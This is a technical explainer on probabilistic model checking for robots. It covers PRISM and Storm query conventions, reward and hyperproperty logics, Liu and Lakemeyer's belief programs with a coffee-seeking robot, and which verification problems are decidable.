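PRISM treats a formula with a probability bound as true only if every policy meets the bound. Lahijanian and colleagues treat the same formula as true if at least one policy does. If some policies meet the bound and others don't, the formula is therefore false in PRISM but true under their reading. PRISM's convention suits verification and theirs suits synthesis, but a buyer who finds only the formula in a contract can't tell which was meant.

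The right convention depends on who makes the choice. If something in the robot's surroundings makes it, such as the cleaners in the corridor, the property should hold for every policy. If the robot is choosing its own manoeuvre, the designer needs only one policy that satisfies the property, and can then install it.

Some models contain both choices made by the controller and choices made by its surroundings, and a plain MDP doesn't distinguish them. In *Strategy Synthesis for Autonomous Agents using PRISM*, Giaquinta, Hoffmann and colleagues modeled a drone that searches a grid for objects. When they checked a fixed controller, the open choices represented uncertainty about how long each action takes. They removed that uncertainty when they used PRISM to design the controller, because a controller can't choose how long its actions take. A game between the controller and its surroundings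 would have distinguished the two kinds of choice, but the tools for games couldn't handle models of that size.

The notation for such games names the players who must ensure the bound. In PRISM-games, an extension of PRISM, `<<1>> P>=0.97 [ F "docked" ]` means that player 1 can ensure a probability of at least 0.97 of eventually docking, whatever the other players do. If the angle brackets are empty, the bound must hold whatever strategies the players use. If player 1 is the docking robot, the first formula is true and the version with empty brackets is false.

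When a formula covers every policy, the formula and its apparent opposite can both be false. P≥0.97 [ F docked ] and P<0.97 [ F docked ] are both false of the robot, because some policies fall on each side of the bound. To state that at least one policy docks with probability above 0.97, we write ¬P≤0.97 [ F docked ], which denies that every policy stays at or below 0.97.

A guarantee for every policy also depends on which options the modeller lists. If the robot may also choose to wait, one possible policy is to wait forever, and the minimum probability of docking drops from 0.952 to zero even though the hardware is the same. The modeller would have to limit the waiting or fix a policy before the property could hold.

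When a designer wants one policy to meet several requirements, checking them one at a time isn't enough. One policy gives the robot a probability of at least 0.90 of docking within three attempts, and another gives it at least 0.975 of docking eventually, but no single policy achieves both. A good compromise is to be careful on the first attempt, fast on the next two and careful from then on, which gives 0.903 and 0.969. Storm's *Properties* describes a query, multi(...), that takes a list of bounds and checks whether a single policy can meet them all. If the user leaves the bounds open, Storm computes the curve of best trade-offs.

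### Asking for a value, a cost or an average

A threshold formula returns only true or false, so it doesn't show how narrowly the original robot fails with six attempts. Model checkers therefore also accept queries such as P=? [ F<=6 "docked" ], which returns the probability itself. For an MDP there are two such queries, Pmin=? and Pmax=?, which return 0.952 and 0.980 for eventual docking with both manoeuvres. Storm rejects a plain P=? on an MDP because it doesn't specify whether to return the minimum or the maximum. A query doesn't replace the requirement, because someone still has to decide how high the probability must be.

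Other requirements are about amounts, such as time, energy or the number of collisions. For these, the modeller attaches numbers to states or actions, and a second operator, R, bounds their expected total. These numbers are usually called rewards, even when they measure something to be minimised. Kwiatkowska and colleagues give the example of a robot on a grid that should enter a hazardous cell at most 1.5 times on average in its first 20 steps. They give that cell a reward of 1 and write R≤1.5 [ C≤20 ], where C stands for the cumulative total.

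If each attempt by the docking robot has a reward of 1, the query R=? [ F ("docked" | "fallen") ] gives the expected number of attempts until the robot docks or falls. This is 1/0.63 ≈ 1.59 for the fast manoeuvre and 1/0.51 ≈ 1.96 for the careful one. The query R=? [ F "docked" ] gives infinity because the robot sometimes falls. As PRISM's *Reward-based properties* explains, the expected total is infinite whenever the probability of reaching the target is below 1.

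That fix has a drawback, because a fall now counts as finishing. A third manoeuvre that drove the robot straight off the platform would have an expected cost of 1, the lowest of the three. A designer who uses a tool to minimise the cost should therefore also bound the probability of falling.

In Giaquinta and colleagues' drone missions, time and success happened to improve together. They used PRISM to find the policy with the lowest expected mission time, leaving open when the drone should recharge. Under the resulting policy, the drone recharged when it was near its base, instead of waiting for the battery to drop to a set level. In one layout, this cut the expected mission time from 285.8 to 138.0 and raised the probability of success from 0.949 to 0.975. Success also rose in the other five layouts they report.

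An average can also hide bad runs. The fast robot needs 1.59 attempts on average, but about one run in twenty needs more than three. If the owner cares about long waits, the requirement should specify the probability of finishing by a deadline.

### Attaching properties to a real robot

The docking robot has three states with obvious names, but the model of a real controller can have billions of states, and a tool may have generated most of its variables. Ye and Woodcock worked with RoboChart, a notation in which roboticists draw a controller as state machines. Software translates the drawing into a PRISM model and adds locks, program counters and intermediate states. To write a PCTL\* formula about this model, a roboticist would have to know what all these additions mean.

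Ye and Woodcock's remedy is RoboCertProb, which has the semantics of PCTL\*, but the user refers to parts of the drawing by name and writes keywords such as "Finally" and "Globally" instead of F and G. A query begins "Prob=? of [Finally ...]". The software translates each query into PRISM's language.

One of the two real robots they tried it on treats crops with ultraviolet light. The hazard they studied is a person standing in the robot's red zone while it moves from one row of plants to the next. Their model includes the people, the system that detects them and the robot. They had first written it directly in PRISM, but found it hard to get the timing between the three right and expected errors whenever the design changed.

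The twelve scenarios differ in how accurate the detector is and how aware people are of the danger. In one, the detector is poor and a person approaches deliberately, so the probability of walking into the red zone is 1 and the probability of being aware of the risk is 0.01. Checking the property computes the probability of the hazard at time t, and the scenario repeats this for each value of t from 1 to 19. In this way, 90 lines of properties and 150 lines of settings produced 229 checks, which took a few minutes in total.

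The time t is a variable in the model that counts clock ticks. Ye and Woodcock avoided step bounds such as F≤10 because one arrow in a RoboChart drawing can become several steps in the generated model. In their example of the wandering robot, a single move at the end of the line takes four steps. The same precaution would help with the docking robot. If a modeller later splits each attempt into approaching, aligning and touching, F (docked ∧ attempts ≤ 3) would still allow three attempts, but F≤3 would allow only one.

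RoboCertProb users still need some knowledge of PRISM to write the modules that specify how the surroundings affect the robot, which Ye and Woodcock acknowledge is at odds with their aim.

### Comparing one run with another

PCTL only compares a probability with a fixed number, so it cannot express a requirement that compares two probabilities. Suppose the owner wants the robot to dock just as reliably with a load as without one. A PCTL formula can require a probability of at least 0.95 in both cases, but the robot could meet that with 0.95 when loaded and 0.99 when empty.

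*HyperPCTL* (2018) introduces a logic for such comparisons. PCTL and PCTL\* refer to one path at a time, whereas a HyperPCTL formula can name several starting states and relate what happens from each. In simplified notation, the owner's requirement is

∀s ∀s′ ( loaded(s) ∧ empty(s′) → P( F docked from s ) = P( F docked from s′ ) )

where s and s′ range over the states in which a docking run can begin.

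Privacy requirements often have this form. Probabilistic noninterference, the example in *HyperPCTL*, means that secret information does not affect the probabilities of what an outsider can observe. If a mail robot takes the back corridor more often when it carries a letter from the legal department, someone who watches long enough can learn who is writing to whom. No single run violates the requirement, because each route is acceptable on its own.

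A related logic, HyperPCTL\*, names individual traces, so one formula can describe several runs together. For example, it can express the probability that two independent runs of the fast docking program succeed on the same attempt. Both have to miss k − 1 times and then dock, so the probability is the sum of (0.37ᵏ⁻¹ × 0.60)² over all k, or 0.36/(1 − 0.37²) ≈ 0.417. *Statistical Model Checking for Hyperproperties* (2019) proves that HyperPCTL\* can express everything PCTL\* can, and gives a Markov chain and a formula for which PCTL\* has no equivalent. For some properties, it is simpler to put two copies of the robot into one model and use an ordinary PCTL formula, but if one copy has a million states, the combined model can have up to a trillion. *Bayesian Statistical Model Checking for Multi-agent Systems using HyperPCTL* (2022) instead uses sampling to check HyperPCTL\* formulas about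 systems of several agents.

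## How can a property refer to what the robot believes?

The formulas so far describe facts, such as whether the robot is docked. A robot's program cannot observe such facts directly, so it estimates where the robot is from sensor readings and a record of the robot's commands. If a docking robot's program concludes that the robot is almost certainly on the dock, it switches off the motors, even if the robot has not docked. Someone verifying this robot may therefore want a property about the estimate, such as "with probability at least 0.95, the robot becomes certain within seven attempts that it has docked".

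That sentence involves two probabilities. "Certain" refers to a degree of belief, which the program computes as it runs, while 0.95 is the probability that a run turns out this way. PCTL has an operator only for the second. A modeller could label states with "certain" as an atomic proposition, but would first have to work out what the robot believes after every possible history of commands and readings.

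### From histories of actions to belief programs

The language that handles both probabilities grew out of the situation calculus, which John McCarthy introduced in 1963 to describe a changing world in ordinary logic. A situation is a history of actions. S₀ is the situation in which nothing has happened, and do(a, s) is the situation that results from doing action a in situation s. For example, do(walk(L), do(pickup(A), S₀)) is the history in which a robot picked up object A and then walked to L. A fluent is a quantity or fact that can change from one situation to the next, such as the robot's position.

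A logical description of an action must specify what the action leaves unchanged as well as what it changes, and the difficulty of doing this concisely is called the frame problem. For example, dropping a cup may break it but doesn't change its colour, and without an axiom saying so, we can't infer the cup's colour afterwards. Raymond Reiter solved this by writing one axiom per fluent that lists every way in which any action can change it. For example, an object is broken after an action if and only if the action dropped it and it was fragile, the action set off a bomb next to it, or it was already broken and the action didn't repair it.

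Golog, which Hector Levesque and colleagues published in 1997, builds programs out of such actions. *Logic, Probability and Action* (Belle 2020) describes Golog programs as ranging from a fixed sequence of actions to an instruction to keep trying any action until the goal holds. Most useful programs lie in between. Because every basic instruction is an action with axioms, a question about the program becomes a question about what the axioms imply.

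Early Golog had no account of how noise affects what a robot believes. Fahiem Bacchus, Joseph Halpern and Levesque supplied one in 1999, in *Reasoning about Noisy Sensors and Effectors in the Situation Calculus*. Their action advance(x, y) works like the mail robot's move(x, y), with a requested and an actual distance. A robot that has asked to move 3.0 units can't tell advance(3.0, 3.2) from advance(3.0, 2.8), so it has to consider both possible. The weight of a history is the weight of the history before it multiplied by the likelihood of the latest action, and the degree of belief in a statement φ is

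Bel(φ) = (total weight of the possible histories in which φ holds) / (total weight of all possible histories)

In one of their examples, a robot believes that it is at position 10 with probability 1/2, and at 8, 9, 11 or 12 with probability 1/8 each. Its sensor shows the true position half the time, is one too high a quarter of the time, and is one too low a quarter of the time. The sensor now shows 11. The weight of position 10 becomes 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/8, that of position 11 becomes 1/8 × 1/2 = 1/16, and that of position 12 becomes 1/8 × 1/4 = 1/32. Positions 8 and 9 get weight 0. Dividing by the total gives probabilities of 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7 for positions 10, 11 and 12, so the robot still considers 10 the most likely. A second reading of 11 makes positions 10 and 11 equally likely, at 4/9 each. Noisy movement spreads the belief over more positions.

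The likelihoods can depend on circumstances. For example, a slippery floor can make the wheels less accurate, and a camera might detect a book only when the light is on. Suppose a robot with such a camera considers all four combinations of light and book equally likely. If it sees the book, it should become certain that the light is on. If it updated only on the fact that there is a book, it would still assign a probability of 1/2 to the light being on.

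In 2015, Vaishak Belle and Levesque turned this account into a programming language. In a belief program, the conditions after "if" and "while" refer to the agent's degrees of belief, as in "while you are less than 90% sure that the wall is within a metre, read the sonar". Belle explains that the programmer writes the moves and readings as though they were exact, and the system that runs the program updates the beliefs. The programmer is expected to follow each group of moves with enough readings to make the robot confident again. One way to run such a program is to keep a large sample of weighted possible states and calculate the degree of a belief by adding up the weights of the states in which it is true.

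### Why the older notation was awkward

In the situation calculus, the robot's beliefs, the execution of its program and the property to verify must all be written as formulas that either follow from a set of axioms or don't. Even degrees of belief are hard to express this way, because a sum over possible histories has no direct equivalent in first-order logic, where "for all" ranges over individual things. Bacchus, Halpern and Levesque therefore define the sum in second-order logic, where "for all" can also range over functions and sets. Belle notes that expanding belief formulas in this way produces a very large number of sentences for a computer to search through.

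Properties about time are harder to express, because the situation calculus has no operator for "eventually". *A Framework for Belief-based Programs and Their Verification* (Liu and Lakemeyer, 2025) shows how one would write "every request eventually gets a response" in the older style. One first needs a relation that links each stage of the program's execution to the possible next stages. The stages from which a response eventually comes are then defined as the smallest set that contains every stage at which the response has just happened, and every stage that has at least one successor and whose successors are all in the set. Defining the smallest set requires a comparison with every other set that meets these conditions, which again takes second-order logic. In temporal logic the whole requirement is G(request → F response).

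The older style is hard to read, and it relies on second-order axioms. No algorithm can decide in general what follows from such axioms, so a verification problem stated this way is undecidable regardless of the particular robot.

Liu and Lakemeyer proposed a replacement in 2022 and revised it for the 2025 journal article. It uses a modal logic with built-in operators for "after this action" and "believes with probability r". The logic defines these operators in terms of possible worlds. A world specifies the value of every fluent at the start and after every sequence of actions, and the robot's beliefs are a probability distribution over worlds. The sums are now part of the definition of truth, so the person who writes a property never has to write them out. Liu and Lakemeyer also keep the sums finite by allowing each action only finitely many outcomes and each initial belief only finitely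 many values.

### A robot looking for coffee

Liu and Lakemeyer's running example is a robot on a line of whole-numbered positions, with coffee at position 2. The robot can try to move one unit east, and it can use a sensor to check for coffee where it stands. It has no way to move west. Its position is the fluent hpos, and in words the axioms are:

```
hpos after an action      = old hpos + y   if the action was east(x, y)
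                          = old hpos       otherwise
likelihood of east(x, y)  = 0.5            if y = x or y = x + 1
                          = 0              otherwise
likelihood of "coffee"    = 1              if hpos = 2
                          = 0              otherwise
likelihood of "no coffee" = 0              if hpos = 2
                          = 1              otherwise
```

When the robot tries to move one unit, it moves one or two units with equal probability and can't tell which. The sensor is perfectly accurate. At the start the robot is certain that it is at position 0, but the axioms require only that hpos ≤ 0, so it could be wrong.

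The program is three lines long:

```
while B(hpos = 2) < 1 do
    east(1) | sensecoffee
endWhile
```

B(hpos = 2) is the robot's degree of belief that it is at the coffee. The vertical bar means that the robot may take either of the two actions. The robot continues until it is certain.

To update the belief after a move, we take each position the robot thought possible, shift it by each distance the robot might have moved, and multiply the probabilities. If the robot is certain it starts at 0, one move gives positions 1 and 2 a probability of 0.5 each. To update after a reading, we multiply each position's probability by the likelihood of that reading there, then divide by the total. If the sensor detects coffee, position 1 gets 0.5 × 0 = 0 and position 2 gets 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. Dividing by the total of 0.5 gives position 2 a probability of 1, so the robot is now certain that it is at 2.

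| What the robot has done and read | Its belief about its position |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0 for certain |
| Moved once | 1 or 2, with probability 0.5 each |
| Moved once, then read "coffee" | 2 for certain |
| Moved once, then read "no coffee" | 1 for certain |
| Moved twice without sensing | 2, 3 or 4, with probabilities 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25 |

### Two probabilities in one formula

Liu and Lakemeyer ask two questions about this program. P1 asks whether the robot has a probability higher than 0.5 of becoming certain within two steps that it has reached the coffee. P2 asks whether it is almost certain to reach that state of certainty eventually. They write the properties as

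P1: P≥0.5 [ F≤2 B(hpos = 2 : 1) ]

P2: P=1 [ F B(hpos = 2 : 1) ]

where B(hpos = 2 : 1) means that the robot believes with probability 1 that it is at position 2. The grammar is that of PCTL, except that statements about belief take the place of atomic propositions.

B measures probability over the worlds that the robot considers possible at one moment, so it depends only on the robot's beliefs. P instead measures probability over the runs that can follow from a state, and those probabilities depend on the actual world.

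The robot's degree of belief and the true probability can be equal. If the robot starts at 0 and moves once, it believes with probability 0.5 that it is at the coffee, and it is there in half of all runs. If it starts at −1 instead, it still believes this with probability 0.5 after one move, but the true probability is zero because it can't have got further than position 1. A robot that starts at 0 but is convinced that it is at 5 still reaches the coffee in half of all runs, although its degree of belief that it is there is zero.

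Liu and Lakemeyer, citing a 2006 paper by Beauquier, Rabinovich and Slissenko, report that some formulas containing both operators can't be translated into formulas containing only B or only P. This is because P depends on how the possible futures branch out from a state, and B doesn't. For example, if we replace the coffee program with one that only ever senses, the robot's beliefs at the start stay the same, but its chance of ever becoming certain that it has found the coffee drops to zero.

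### Why both properties fail

The coffee program satisfies neither property. Like PRISM, Liu and Lakemeyer count a P formula as true only if it holds under every policy. However, they consider only policies that rely on what the robot can observe, as in a POMDP. The formula must also hold for every starting position that the axioms allow.

Over two steps, the robot has four possible combinations of actions. If it really starts at 0, they give these results:

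| First action | Second action | Probability of becoming certain within two steps |
|---|---|---|
| Move | Sense | 0.5 |
| Move | Move | 0 |
| Sense | Move | 0 |
| Sense | Sense | 0 |

P1 fails because three of the four combinations fall short. P2 fails because the program allows a policy under which the robot stays where it is and senses forever, reading "no coffee" every time and never learning anything new.

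P2 also fails under every policy that a sensible designer might install instead. From position 0, the robot lands on the coffee with its first move with probability 0.5. With probability 0.25, it moves to position 1 and then to 2. With the remaining probability of 0.25, it moves to 1 and then past the coffee to 3, and it can't go back. The robot can be certain that it is at position 2 only after a "coffee" reading, which the sensor gives only there. The probability of P2's outcome therefore can't exceed 0.75. A robot that senses after every move achieves 0.75, while one that always moves twice before sensing achieves only 0.25. To satisfy P2, the designer would have to let the robot move west and also rule out endless sensing.

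P1's English version also differs from its formula. The English requires a probability "higher than 0.5", while the formula requires at least 0.5, and the best policy from position 0 reaches exactly 0.5. The mismatch doesn't affect Liu and Lakemeyer's verdict, since P1 fails on either reading. But if the loop were improved to say "move, then sense" and left no choices open, the program would satisfy the formula from position 0 but not the English version.

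The starting position also differs between the two versions. Liu and Lakemeyer's informal description puts the robot at 0, but their axioms allow any position up to 0. From −1, the robot can't reach the coffee in one move, and if it uses both steps to move, it has none left for sensing. The probability in P1 is then zero under every policy, so the improved program would still fail P1 until somebody changed the axioms to match the description.

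A wrong belief about the starting position can also make the belief update undefined. Suppose the robot starts at −1, senses after every move and happens to move one unit each time. After two moves it is at position 1, but because of its readings it believes it is at 3. The third move takes it to the coffee, and the sensor detects coffee. By now the robot considers only positions 4 and 5 possible, and a "coffee" reading has likelihood zero at both, so the update would divide by zero. Liu and Lakemeyer guard against impossible readings by requiring the robot to know the true axioms for moving and sensing, but that requirement doesn't cover where the robot starts.

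### Certain and wrong

When the 2025 robot becomes certain that it has found the coffee, it is always right, because its sensor never detects coffee anywhere else. *On the Verification of Belief Programs* (Liu and Lakemeyer, 2022) describes the earlier version, in which the robot has a worse sensor and trusts it completely.

| True position | Actual chance of a "coffee" reading | Chance the robot assumes |
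|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 2 (the coffee) | 0.8 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Anywhere else | 0 | 0 |

Movement differs too. When this robot asks to move one unit east, it either does so or stays where it is, with equal probability. Its true starting position is again 0 or below, and it believes that it is at 0 or 1 with probability 0.5 each. The program is:

```
while B(h = 2) < 1 do
    while Conf(h, 0.5) ≤ 0.5 do
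        sencfe
    endWhile
    east(1)
endWhile
```

Here h is the position, sencfe is the sensing action, and Conf(h, 0.5) is the robot's degree of belief that its position is within 0.5 of its expected position. At the start the expected position is 0.5. Both possible positions, 0 and 1, are within 0.5 of that, so the confidence is 1 and the robot moves. It now believes that it is at 0, 1 or 2 with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. The expected position is 1 and the confidence has dropped to 0.5, so the robot senses. If it reads "coffee", it becomes certain that it is at 2 and stops.

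The first property for this robot is P≥0.05 [ F≤2 B(h = 2 : 1) ], which requires a probability of at least 0.05 that the robot becomes certain within two steps that it has found the coffee. Liu and Lakemeyer calculate that the probability from position 0 is 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. The 0.5 is the chance that the robot moves to position 1, and the 0.1 is the chance that the sensor then wrongly detects coffee. The robot moves only once in two steps, so it can't have reached position 2, and its belief is false in every run that contributes to the 0.05.

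The program as a whole still fails the property, because a robot that starts below 0 can't get even a false reading within two steps. If the axioms had fixed the start at 0, the program would have passed, and its owner would have had a verified guarantee about finding coffee that the robot could meet only through a false reading.

With more time the robot does find the coffee, but it keeps making mistakes. Each round of this program consists of one move and one reading, so we can follow the true position and the belief together. From position 0, the probabilities are:

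| Steps allowed | Certain that it is at the coffee | Certain and right | Certain and wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| 6 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| No limit | 0.93 | 0.73 | 0.20 |

In the remaining 7% of runs, the robot goes past the coffee and never becomes certain. In more than a fifth of the runs where it does become certain, it ends in the wrong place, but these runs still count as successes under a property that refers only to the robot's beliefs.

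A property about belief therefore needs a companion about fact. For this robot, two natural companions are

P≥0.7 [ F ( B(h = 2 : 1) ∧ h = 2 ) ]

P≤0.01 [ F ( B(h = 2 : 1) ∧ h ≠ 2 ) ]

The first property requires the robot to be certain and right in at least 70% of runs, and the robot meets this requirement. The second allows it to be certain and wrong in at most 1% of runs, and the robot far exceeds that limit. A designer might write both because a robot that rarely becomes certain could satisfy the second and still be useless.

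A property that refers only to facts about the world wouldn't be enough either. The robot stands at position 2, where the coffee is, at some point in about 82% of runs, but it recognises the coffee in only 73%. In another 9% of runs, it fails to recognise the coffee there and moves on.

### Why the language has only belief formulas

Neither companion is a legal formula in Liu and Lakemeyer's language, where a fact such as h = 2 can appear only inside a B operator. They say they restrict the language this way because they want to study the robot's strategies for reaching some state as the robot itself sees it. Since they consider only policies based on what the robot knows, they describe the goals in terms of what it believes.

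They also mention the alternative of allowing formulas about facts and considering all policies, including those that depend on information the robot doesn't have. The question would then be whether a strategy for reaching the goal exists in the physical world. The answers can be quite different. In the 2025 example, a robot that starts at 0 and moves twice has a 0.75 probability of being at the coffee at some point within those two steps, but its best chance of being certain that it is there in that time is 0.5.

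Neither option is quite right for a deployed robot, because its policies should use only what it can observe, but its owner also cares where it really is. Ordinary verification of POMDPs already accounts for both. The grid robot with two cells that looked the same had to choose its moves from its observations, but whether it succeeded depended on the cell it had actually reached.

Extending the language this way looks feasible. Liu and Lakemeyer evaluate each formula against the robot's beliefs, an actual world and a history of actions. The world and the history together determine whether h = 2, so the paper's definition of truth would cover both companions if the grammar allowed them.

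The 2025 version would need another change to describe a robot that trusts a bad sensor, because it requires the robot to know the true axioms for its sensors and movements. That requirement rules out the 2022 robot. It simplifies the belief updates, but also excludes a kind of error that a designer would especially want to catch before deployment. The 2022 version has no such requirement, so it is the better starting point for properties about robots that are certain and wrong.

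## Which properties can a computer check, and which can it not?

Liu and Lakemeyer worked out by hand that the coffee robot's program fails both of its properties. An engineer would rather have a tool that takes any belief program and any property and correctly reports whether the program satisfies the property. If such a tool can exist, the verification problem is called decidable.

A type of yes-or-no question is decidable if a single algorithm answers every instance correctly and always finishes. "Is this whole number prime?" is decidable, because a computer can try every possible divisor. If no such algorithm exists, the question is undecidable, and any tool for it will give a wrong answer or run forever on some instances. Many instances may still be easy, as the coffee program was.

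### Why finite Markov chains and MDPs are easy

A computer can check a PCTL formula on a finite Markov chain using arithmetic. To find the probability that the robot eventually docks, it solves one linear equation for each state from which the robot can still dock, such as x = 0.60 + 0.37x, where x is the probability of docking from that state. Solving n such equations by ordinary elimination takes roughly n³ operations. If the robot must dock within k steps, the computer instead does k rounds of multiplication and addition.

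In an MDP, each equation also has to pick the best or worst action. For the robot with a fast and a careful manoeuvre, the highest probability of docking is the solution of

x = max(0.60 + 0.37x, 0.50 + 0.49x)

which is 0.980. These are Bellman equations, and Volk and colleagues describe solving them as the central step of probabilistic model checking. To see why the problem is decidable, recall that some memoryless policy always achieves the best chance of eventually reaching a target. A finite MDP has only finitely many memoryless policies, so a computer could in principle try them all. With ten states and two actions in each, there are 1,024.

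This argument does not hold for a POMDP. The robot doesn't know its state, so a good policy may have to depend on the full history of what the robot has done and observed, which can grow without limit. According to *Tools at the Frontiers of Quantitative Verification* (2024), even whether the probability of reaching a set of states exceeds a threshold is undecidable for POMDPs.

### A robot with no sensors

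Suppose the docking robot has lost all its sensors and must follow a list of commands written in advance. It starts out of line with the dock. The command "align" brings it into line with probability 1/2 and otherwise changes nothing. The command "reverse" docks the robot if it is in line and sends it off the platform if it isn't. Is there a list of commands that docks the robot with probability at least 0.999?

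Aligning n times and then reversing succeeds with probability 1 − 1/2ⁿ, so ten aligns are enough. A computer that tried every list, shortest first, would find this one. But if we required a probability of exactly 1, the same search would never end, because longer lists approach 1 without reaching it. We know this from the formula. From the search alone, we couldn't tell even after a million failures whether the next list would succeed.

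This robot is a probabilistic automaton, a kind of model that Michael Rabin began to study in 1963. The automaton has finitely many states and a finite alphabet of letters, which here are the two commands. Each letter has a matrix M of transition probabilities. A word is a finite sequence of letters, and its acceptance probability is the chance that the automaton is in an accepting state, such as "docked", after reading the word. The emptiness problem is to decide whether any word has an acceptance probability above a threshold λ, or in symbols, whether some choice of matrices gives

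πᵀ M₁ M₂ … Mₘ f > λ

where π is the starting distribution and f has a 1 for each accepting state and a 0 for every other.

*Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness is Undecidable* (Rote, 2024) presents three proofs that no algorithm can decide whether a probabilistic finite automaton accepts some word with probability above a given threshold. Masakazu Nasu and Namio Honda published the earliest in 1969. A later proof by Anne Condon and Richard Lipton is easier to picture. The input word is supposed to record a computation by a simple machine with two counters. The automaton has too little memory to store the counters, but it can flip coins to test whether their values match from one line of the record to the next. The automaton then accepts some word with high probability exactly when the machine halts, and no algorithm can decide whether such machines halt.

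Rote shows that the problem is undecidable even for automata with only two letters and transition probabilities of 0, 1/2 and 1, and also for one fixed automaton with 11 states where only the starting distribution varies. Accepting a rough answer doesn't make the problem decidable, because no algorithm can reliably distinguish automata that accept some word with probability above 0.99 from automata that accept no word with probability above 0.01.

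### How a belief program imitates an automaton

*Verification and Control of Partially Observable Probabilistic Real-Time Systems* (2015) points out that probabilistic automata are a special case of POMDPs. Liu and Lakemeyer prove that belief programs can simulate these automata too. They represent the automaton's state with one fluent and each letter with one action, whose outcome likelihoods come from that letter's transition matrix. The robot knows the starting state and these likelihoods and has no sensors, so its degrees of belief after any sequence of actions equal the automaton's probabilities after the corresponding word.

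For the robot without sensors, the program is

```
while B(docked) < 0.999 do
    align | reverse
endWhile
```

and the property is P=1 [ G B(docked) < 0.999 ]. In words, it is certain that the robot's belief that it has docked stays below 0.999 forever. The property must hold under every policy, and without sensors a policy amounts to a list of commands. The program therefore satisfies the property exactly when no list reaches 0.999. Here one does, so the property is false. An algorithm that could verify every belief program would solve the emptiness problem for every automaton, which is impossible.

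The 2022 version of the proof used the formula P>0 [ F B(docked) ≥ 0.999 ] instead. That formula doesn't work, because it too must hold under every policy, and a robot that only ever aligns never comes to believe it has docked. The journal version corrects this.

### Restrictions that work for ordinary Golog

Golog programs without probabilities are also undecidable in general, but researchers have found large families that a computer can verify. Hofmann and Claßen (2024), in *LTLf Synthesis on First-Order Agent Programs in Nondeterministic Environments*, survey them. Most of the results require formulas with at most two variables, though these may include counting, as in "at most three cups are dirty". They also limit how actions can affect the world:

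| Restriction | What it means | Example that satisfies it |
|---|---|---|
| Local-effect | An action changes only the objects it names | Picking up a cup changes only that cup |
| Acyclic | Which objects change may depend on other fluents, but never in a circle | Moving a tray moves everything on it |
| Flat | The condition for which objects change contains no "some" or "all" | A master button flips every switch on its panel |
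| Bounded | Every situation describes at most a fixed number of objects | A café never has more than 20 open orders |

All these results depend on replacing the infinitely many situations a program can reach with a finite abstraction. Random outcomes don't necessarily prevent this. Liu and Lakemeyer cite a 2017 result by Jens Claßen and Benjamin Zarrieß that verification is decidable for a version of Golog with stochastic actions, under similar restrictions. In that version, the agent can observe the state of its environment, which a belief program's agent can't.

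Liu and Lakemeyer therefore tested whether restrictions of this kind would rescue belief programs. They first removed two other possible sources of undecidability. They limited arithmetic to adding and multiplying real numbers, for which Alfred Tarski had found a decision procedure, and they left out Golog's "pick" operator, which lets a program choose an action's argument freely. Then they varied what the action theory, the set of axioms about actions, may say:

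| Likelihood of an action's outcomes | Effect of each outcome | Decidable? |
|---|---|---|
| May depend on the state | Never depends on the state | No |
| Never depends on the state | Local-effect: may depend on the state | No |
| Never depends on the state | Never depends on the state | Open |

The robot without sensors shows why fixing only one column doesn't help. In the version above, the likelihoods depend on the state, since "align" has an even chance of failing when the robot is out of line and no chance of failing when it is already in line. We can describe the same robot with fixed likelihoods by having "align" always flip a fair coin. If the coin lands heads and the robot is out of line, the robot moves into line, and nothing changes otherwise. This moves the dependence on the state from the likelihoods to the effects without changing the robot's behavior. The full proof uses automata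 with a single random transition, for which the emptiness problem is already undecidable.

Fixed likelihoods also rule out sensing, because a reading that is equally likely in every state gives the robot no information about which state it is in. Verification is therefore undecidable even for robots that never sense anything.

For the open case, Liu and Lakemeyer conjecture that belief programs can imitate only some automata. This seems plausible because, if neither the likelihood nor the effect depends on the state, an action that changes a fluent gives it a random value unrelated to the old one. The robot without sensors needs the old value, since each "align" helps only because the effects of the earlier ones persist.

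### What a deadline makes possible

Liu and Lakemeyer make the problem decidable by restricting the property instead of the program. Every "until", "eventually" and "always" must have a deadline, and no P may appear inside another P. The 2025 version allows "and", "or" and "not" between P formulas, which the 2022 version didn't. P1, which requires the coffee robot to become certain within two steps, meets these restrictions, but P2 doesn't because its "eventually" has no deadline. Effects and likelihoods may depend on the state in any way, so the coffee robot is allowed even though its moves aren't local-effect.

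A deadline makes the runs finite, but it leaves infinitely many worlds to check. The coffee robot, for example, may start at any position up to 0. The procedure sorts these worlds into groups:

1. Find the longest deadline in the property, k. For P1 it is 2.
2. List every statement that could matter. These are the axioms about the start, the conditions that likelihoods depend on, the program's tests, and the statements about belief in the property. For the coffee robot, one of them is "the position is 2".
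3. For every sequence of up to k actions with their outcomes, work out which of the statements hold afterwards. Two starting worlds have the same type if they agree on all of this. There are finitely many sequences and statements, so there are finitely many types.
4. Build one finite POMDP for each type. Its states record the actions so far and the part of the program that is left to run, and its observations are the robot's possible beliefs.
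5. Check the property on each POMDP with a tool such as PRISM or Storm. The program satisfies the property if every POMDP does.

For P1, Liu and Lakemeyer find three types, with the robot starting at 0, at −1 or further west. Read strictly, their definition also separates −2 from the positions below it, because two long moves from −2 end at the coffee. This doesn't change the verdict, since a robot that starts below 0 can't get a "coffee" reading within two steps. The POMDP for position 0 has eight states and five observations and already violates P1.

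A decidable property can still take a long time to check. At each step the coffee robot can move one unit, move two units, read "coffee" or read "no coffee", so there are 4ᵏ sequences of length k to consider. That is 16 for P1 but over a million for a deadline of ten steps. This is a common problem with decidable fragments. In *Towards Bridging the Gap Between High-Level Reasoning and Execution on Robots*, Hofmann (2023) proved that an algorithm can construct controllers for Golog programs with timing constraints, but found that the method doesn't scale well.

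### Searching without a deadline

A tool can also handle "eventually" by trying longer and longer deadlines. *Verifying Belief-Based Programs via Symbolic Dynamic Programming* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2023) presents an algorithm that does this for properties of the form "the probability of eventually reaching this belief is at most τ". For each number of steps, the algorithm computes the highest probability that any policy can achieve. It works backwards from the goal, much as we did for the docking robot with three attempts left, but its tables contain formulas instead of individual states. One entry, such as "0.2 if the robot starts at 0", can therefore cover infinitely many situations.

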